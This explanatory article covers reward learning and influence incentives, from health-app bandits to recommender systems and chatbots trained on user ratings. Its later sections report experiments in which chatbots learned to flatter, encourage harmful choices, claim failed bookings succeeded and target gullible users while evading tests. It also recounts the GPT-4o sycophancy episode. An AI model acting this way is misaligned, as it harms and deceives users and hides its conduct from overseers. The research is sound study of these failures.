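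None of these four trials compared a learner that penalizes messages for their future burden with the same learner without the penalty, so they can't show whether accounting for burden would have made the gains larger or longer lasting. Zhao (2026) also points out in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that the reward is often a short-term behaviour, and that improving it may not improve long-term health. For example, an extra minute of brushing tonight benefits health only if it leads to less dental disease.

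### ADAPT plans for months ahead

ADAPT is meant to close part of this gap by rewarding the learner for how people feel about exercise, which may affect whether they keep it up (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026, *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*). The trial was scheduled to begin in fall 2026 with 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients, about 75 of whom would use the learner for 36 weeks.

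The app decides twice a day from Monday to Saturday whether to suggest some activity. Once a week, it sends a survey about how the person feels about exercise. Twelve decisions share one score, and the learner has to work out which of them helped. Some weeks the learner receives only answers to a three-question version of the survey, or no answers, and has to estimate the score from other data such as steps.

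A diagram drawn up by experts separates two ways in which a suggestion can affect later scores:

- **Benefit:** the suggestion leads to more activity and more pleasant expectations of exercise, which raise the next weekly score.
- **Burden:** the suggestion makes the person use the app less, and they come to see it as less useful. That weakens the following week's activity and expectations, and so lowers the score a week later still.

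A bandit that used only the next score would miss a message's effect on future burden. The learner also needs some sign of burden before the scores fall. In data from an earlier 12-week trial, the best estimate of how useful people found the app came from whether they wore the wristband, opened the app and answered the daily survey. Their direct answers about its usefulness added nothing. A missed survey is therefore informative here, whereas UCB-BOLD needs an answer every day.

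ADAPT's algorithm, randomized least-squares value iteration, estimates the total future reward Q of sending a message and of not sending one. It keeps many randomly varied versions of this estimate. If sending has the higher value in 70% of them, the app sends a message with probability 0.7. This probability always stays between 0.1 and 0.9. The discount factor is 0.9 per week, so a score ten weeks away has about a third of the weight of the next one. In HeartSteps V2, the 0.9 applies to each decision, so a reward's weight falls to about a third after two days.

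Liu and colleagues tested several versions in a simulator based on 28 participants in the earlier trial. The standard version did no better than sending suggestions at random half the time, whether the simulated effects were weak, medium or strong. It had at most 36 scores per person to learn from, so its plan was too noisy to be useful. A version with extra parameters for the value of each week did slightly worse when the effects were weak.

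Only one version beat random sending. It makes two changes to the reward:

1. It adds a bonus when the person starts to find the app more useful and a penalty when they find it less so. This gives the learner an earlier signal of burden.
2. It divides each weekly score among the twelve decisions according to what followed each one, such as the number of steps in the next four hours.

The first change alone made no detectable difference. With both changes, the learner shifted suggestions from the afternoon to the morning and produced higher scores. Liu and colleagues chose this version for the trial, with starting estimates based on the earlier participants' data.

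The planner's gain was clear only when the researchers simulated strong effects of suggestions by strengthening the benefit path. The gain was small when they simulated weak effects by strengthening the burden path, so the planner helped least in the setting where suggestions were most likely to wear people out. If real participants resemble that setting, a simple limit on the number of suggestions might work nearly as well.

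## When the learner gains by changing the person who rates it

A learner that plans ahead takes into account every later effect its actions have on the reward. If the reward is a rating, the learner can raise it by changing how the rater judges. Sometimes this is intended, as with ADAPT, whose weekly survey asks how people feel about exercise and whose designers want those feelings to improve. But a news app could raise its ratings by making readers easier to please, and few readers would want that. Both cases involve an influence incentive, meaning that the best-scoring behaviour includes changing how the rater judges.

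A learner that models fatigue and recovery still has this incentive. The model predicts how past actions affect later rewards, and a planner picks the sequence of actions with the highest predicted total reward. The planner treats both a rested reader and one whom the app has persuaded to like its cheapest content as high-reward states.

### Rewards that change with the person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this problem as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It adds to an ordinary MDP the person's cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects their evaluations. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and actions can change both the outside state s and the person:

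T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ).

An ordinary MDP could include θ in its state, as the models of hidden fatigue do. But it would then have a single reward for each round, usually the one the person gives at the time. The dynamic-reward version can also represent what the same person would have thought of the same action last month. A designer therefore has to decide whose judgement counts. A recommender system trained by reinforcement learning to collect as many clicks as possible over time in effect maximises what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward,

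Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

in which each round counts as the person judges it in that round.

In their main example, an app can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this, so he rates the first one −100. Once converted, he rates each further one +100.

| Round | Bob's state | Reward | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | −100 | −100 |
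| 2 | Converted | +100 | 0 |
| 3 | Converted | +100 | +100 |
| 4 | Converted | +100 | +200 |

The app gets little reward if it leaves Bob as he is. Changing him gains nothing over one or two rounds, but it gives the app the most total reward over three or more.

Unlike in the case where messages wore people out, policy regret gives the wrong answer here, because it counts the ratings Bob would have given after being converted. Showing him conspiracy theories in all 900 rounds earns a total reward of 89,800, so an app that respected his wishes would have a policy regret of more than 80,000.

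A larger initial loss of reward would only lengthen the time before influencing the person increases total reward. Carroll and colleagues prove this for problems with two cognitive states, predictable outcomes and permanent influence. If the long-run average reward after the influence is even slightly higher than the best average without it, every optimal policy influences the person once the horizon is long enough.

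The learner can gain even if the person never comes to approve of the influence. In another of their examples, a person normally scores inaction 5 and influence 0, but under the influence scores inaction 25 and influence 20. The person wants the app to stop in both cases, but over ten rounds constant influence earns 180 and inaction only 50, because influence makes the person a more generous rater.

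We can't tell from the numbers alone whether influence is wrong. Carroll and colleagues apply Bob's numbers to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. A digital trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge at first, but wants more nudges once she is energised. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to Bob's app, although the two problems are mathematically identical.

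It can also be unclear whether a person's preferences have changed. Carroll and colleagues doubt that satiation should usually count as a change, since someone who refuses a second breakfast may like breakfast as much as ever. But a rating reflects both appetite and taste, and current methods of learning from ratings don't fully separate them.

### Clickbait and the planning horizon

Planning only one or two rounds ahead would protect Bob, but not a reader who is shown clickbait. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, clickbait gets more engagement at first but leaves the reader disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards.

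Clickbait works like the earlier message that gains 0.2 now and loses 0.3 in the next round. An app that counts only the current round's reward always chooses clickbait, while one that also counts the next round's reward chooses real news. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

A longer horizon helps here because the learner can take into account that the disillusioned reader will eventually click less, which lowers the reward. In Bob's case, however, the harm disappears from the ratings because the app has changed the person who would have objected.

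No horizon is therefore safe in general. A longer one gives the learner time to influence the person over several steps and to make up for the reward it gives up at first, but it also makes the learner account for delayed harm. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which the learner gains by influencing the person for horizons of 6 to 15 rounds, but not for shorter or longer ones. They also warn that an app that lengthened its horizon to get rid of clickbait might learn how to make people addicted.

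They then compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts. The table shows what seven of them recommend for Bob before his conversion and for a reader who still trusts the app. The eighth relies on a single version of the person, so its recommendation depends on which version is chosen.

| Whose judgement counts | Bob | News reader |
|---|---|---|
| The person's in each round | Convert him | News until the last round |
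| The person's at the end | Convert him | News |
| The person's at the start | Leave him alone | Clickbait |
| The one they would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Clickbait |
| The current one, for the next reward only | Leave him alone | Clickbait |
| The person's in each round, with influence forbidden | Leave him alone | News |
| Every possible version's, with none worse off than without the system | Leave him alone | News |

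If the learner scores outcomes by the person's starting judgement, it will show clickbait, because a trusting reader enjoys it and their later disillusionment doesn't count. This rule can also keep people from changing their views. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when the app learned his tastes, the app would keep him believing in them and pull him back if he changed his mind.

The last two rules do well in both cases, but they would also leave Diana on the couch. Carroll and colleagues conclude that every rule they studied either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful in many settings. Their examples are small and invented, so they show that a rule can fail but not how often it would in practice.

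### Whether a bandit's short horizon protects people

An ordinary bandit ignores later rewards, so it seems to have no reason to change its rater for later gain. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether ignoring later rewards reliably prevents such behaviour. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that a learner's own behaviour causes in its data. The change can be welcome, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted. They were concerned that a learner could score better by causing changes its designers didn't want, and that a small alteration to the training method could make it start doing so.

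In one of their tests, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Its reward also depends on its previous choice.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but cooperating adds 1.0 to the next round's reward. Cooperating stands for any investment in changing the environment, such as winning over a user. A learner that is supposed to be myopic passes the test if it keeps defecting.

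Plain myopic learners almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which tunes learners' settings automatically. It trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often came to cooperate. None of them planned ahead, but those that happened to cooperate earned more in later rounds, so the training method copied them.

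Some learners failed the test without population-based training. One was a myopic form of Q-learning, which estimates each action's immediate reward from experience, much as a simple bandit does. In three of five runs, it continued to cooperate about 80% to 90% of the time. If it had chosen at random, defecting would have averaged 0 and cooperating −0.5. But it usually repeated its last action, so most of its data on defecting came from rounds that paid −0.5, and most of its data on cooperating from rounds that paid 0. This kept the two estimates close together, and the learner kept cooperating.

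Batching, the earlier remedy for carry-over, is designed to use this effect. It would also let an ordinary bandit learn that converting Bob increases its reward, because a first batch of ten rounds of conspiracy theories would average +80.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a fix called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that when one learner changes a copy, another gets the benefit. In most versions of the test, this brought the rate of cooperation close to that of plain learners. With ten learners and selection after every round, however, cooperation was still as high as 20%.

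The fix did not work well in a simulation of news recommendation. There, seeing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and people visit more or less often depending on how much the top article interests them. The recommender had to predict clicks. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and one type usually dominated after a few hundred rounds.

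More accurate recommenders might change users more regardless of the training method, so the researchers also compared the two methods at equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, population-based training changed users more than plain training did, and at low accuracy it changed them less. The simulation shows that a training method can amplify influence, but not how strong the influence is in real life, because the researchers built that influence into the simulation, and even plain training changed the simulated users.

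### Influence without planning

The clickbait example shows that a learner can have an influence incentive even if it works exactly as a myopic bandit should. Carroll and colleagues cite two earlier papers with other one-step examples. If an action can affect the rater before the rating arrives, the learner can raise its reward within the same round. For example, a chatbot can win over a reader with flattery before they score its answer.

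A system can also choose one action at a time and still optimise for the long term, if its reward covers a long period. Carroll and colleagues give the example of YouTube, which in 2016 ranked videos by the watch time it expected over a whole session. The developers of such a system typically repeat three steps:

1. Deploy the recommender and record the total that follows each recommendation.
2. Train a model on these records to predict the total from the user's situation and the recommendation.
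3. Recommend whatever has the highest prediction, and return to step 1.

The model estimates how much a recommendation is worth if the current recommender makes all the later ones. Choosing the recommendation with the highest estimate therefore improves the long-run result, and repeating both steps improves it further. If the estimates are accurate enough, the process converges on the best long-run policy. Real systems may fall short because their estimates are imperfect and their users change for other reasons. Still, Spotify's podcast recommender, with its 59-day reward, is less myopic than its bandit form suggests.

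Learners can also change people without gaining from it. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse a linear contextual bandit that treats users' tastes as fixed, although its recommendations pull those tastes towards the recommended items. Under some conditions it still learns what the population likes. But if it mostly recommends the items it currently estimates to be best and explores little, it can polarise its users. This is a mathematical result about a model of users. It doesn't require the learner to have an incentive to influence them, so removing that incentive doesn't guarantee that people's tastes will stay the same.

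### Penalising changes in preferences

Instead of relying on a short horizon, a designer can estimate how a recommender would change people and subtract a penalty. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose doing this before the system goes live:

1. Use past logs to train a model that estimates a user's current preferences from what they saw and chose.
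2. Simulate how those preferences would develop under the new recommender.
3. Simulate how they would develop under a "safe" alternative.
4. Penalise the recommender for the gap between the two.

If u is a list of the user's preferences and x describes the item they choose, the item's value to them is xᵀu. The gap is

D = Σₜ E[ xₜᵀuₜ − xₜᵀuₜ(safe) ].

Suppose a user picks an article worth 0.9 to them after a month with the recommender. If the article would have been worth only 0.4 to them without the recommender's influence, that round adds 0.5 to the gap. A recommender keeps the penalty low by choosing items the user would also have valued without its influence.

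The method needs an estimate of how the person's preferences would have changed without the learner's influence. Using their initial preferences as the baseline would penalise all change, including changes that would have happened anyway. Carroll and colleagues therefore prefer a baseline of what they call natural shifts, which they approximate by simulating a recommender that picks items at random.

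They tested the method on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning pushed users' tastes towards one spot, and a myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree. By the researchers' measure, which accounts for unwanted shifts, the first recommender was 35% worse than the myopic one. The myopic one was 40% worse than a recommender trained with the penalty, which still kept users engaged. The user model learned from logs predicted the shifts almost as well as the true model.

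Real users would be harder to predict. The method assumes that designers know how preferences lead to choices, and it must predict reactions to recommendations no user has seen yet. A random feed may also be a poor substitute for having no recommender, because it shows people things they would not have looked for. A health app could estimate natural change more directly by giving a randomly chosen group no messages for a while.

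Even a perfect estimate of natural change would not show which changes are good. The penalty would discourage Diana's trainer, because without the trainer she would have stayed on the couch. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders. It can also miss harmful ones. In the 2024 comparison of rules, judging by natural preferences led to clickbait, because readers who had never seen clickbait would have enjoyed it.

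*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) instead removes the learner's incentive to influence the person. In its simplest example, a person blocks a short path. An ordinary planner pushes them into the river and takes the short path. The modified planner evaluates its options as if nothing it did could move the person, so pushing has no benefit and the planner takes a longer path. If the person is already off the short path, the planner can still use it.

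For a recommender, the designer would treat the user's preferences like the person's position. The learner could then respond to changes in the preferences but would not deliberately change them to gain reward. It could still change them by accident, as Lankireddy's bandit does.

### Training a language model on ratings

Training a chatbot on human ratings is usually a contextual bandit problem. The prompt is the context, the response is the action and the score is the reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, the developers' reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Carroll and colleagues note that standard training of this kind optimises only the next response, not the whole conversation.

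The bandit form fits best when paid raters judge separate prompts written by other people. Even then, a rater scores a response after reading it, so a persuasive or flattering response can raise its own score.

When the raters are the chatbot's own users, the assumption that rounds are independent also fails. A response affects the user's next message and their mood when they rate the next answer. Many users return for months, and a memory feature can carry information from one conversation to the next. If the developer retrains the model on these users' ratings, the model learns from people whom earlier versions have influenced. Discounting old ratings, a remedy for drifting preferences, would give the most weight to these influenced ratings.

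Models also tend to know more about users than about paid raters. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A user's messages reveal something about that user, so the model can choose a different approach for each person.

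### Experiments with simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a model learns from users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models, which gave some of its responses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on this feedback and repeated the cycle until its ratings stopped rising.

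The researchers chose four settings where they expected trouble. Conversations about therapy or politics had one scored turn, and those about bookings or personal decisions had two.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the behaviour |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's views | To agree even with extreme views |
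| Booking | A booking that seemed to have worked | To hide errors and claim success |
| Personal decisions | A good experience after a harmful choice | To leave out the risks and encourage the choice |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few training cycles. The researchers saw the same pattern with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one about three times as large as the original chatbot.

A further experiment in the therapy setting made only some users easy to exploit. Their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions suggested independence. Even when only 2% were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give everyone else suitable advice. A contextual bandit would be expected to do this with such ratings, because it uses the context to find the best-scoring action for each kind of person.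 More information about users therefore allows more precise targeting.

The targeting also made the problem harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change after training, and when 2% of users were exploitable, they showed no difference from the original model.

The researchers tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, although it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Having another language model filter out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of their trips, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

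These results show that a simple training method can find and exploit weaknesses in ratings. They don't show how common such weaknesses are, because language models supplied all the ratings and the researchers decided what would please those models. Williams and colleagues call the setup for personal decisions unrealistic. For evidence from real people, they cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human ratings can lead models to mislead raters about factual and coding questions.

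The experiments also provide little evidence about influence over weeks or months. Only the setting with personal decisions included a clear carry-over effect, in which the chatbot's advice changed what the user did and that experience affected the next rating. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than training over one or two steps. Their prediction that better long-horizon methods will make manipulation more effective is plausible, but their experiments did not confirm it.

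### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday, 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

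The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, and it believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI initially thought each change may have contributed. It did not publish a comparison with and without the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

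OpenAI's checks before release had not stopped the update. Its standard tests looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to a small trial in which users seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A test based partly on approval is a poor way to find out whether a model has learned to win approval by flattery.

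In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help if people eventually tire of flattery, as they do of clickbait, or realize that it led to bad advice. It could make things worse if people come to depend on the flattery, because their long-term satisfaction would then be high, like Bob's.

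The episode is evidence from a deployed system that training partly on users' approval can go wrong. It is consistent with influence within a single round, where a response pleases the person about to rate it. OpenAI did not report whether the update changed how people judged later answers, and the model was fully deployed for only a few days.

Researchers do not yet know whether deployed systems gain by changing the same people over months. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much unwanted influence on preferences occurs in practice, and their 2024 paper still leaves open whether real recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies.

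An experiment could provide some of the missing evidence. A company could randomly assign new users to either a model trained on user ratings or one trained without them. After three months, it could ask both groups to rate the same set of answers. If the first group gave flattering answers higher scores than the second group did, the ratings-trained model would have changed its raters. The company could then check whether those changes also raised the scores the model received in everyday use.
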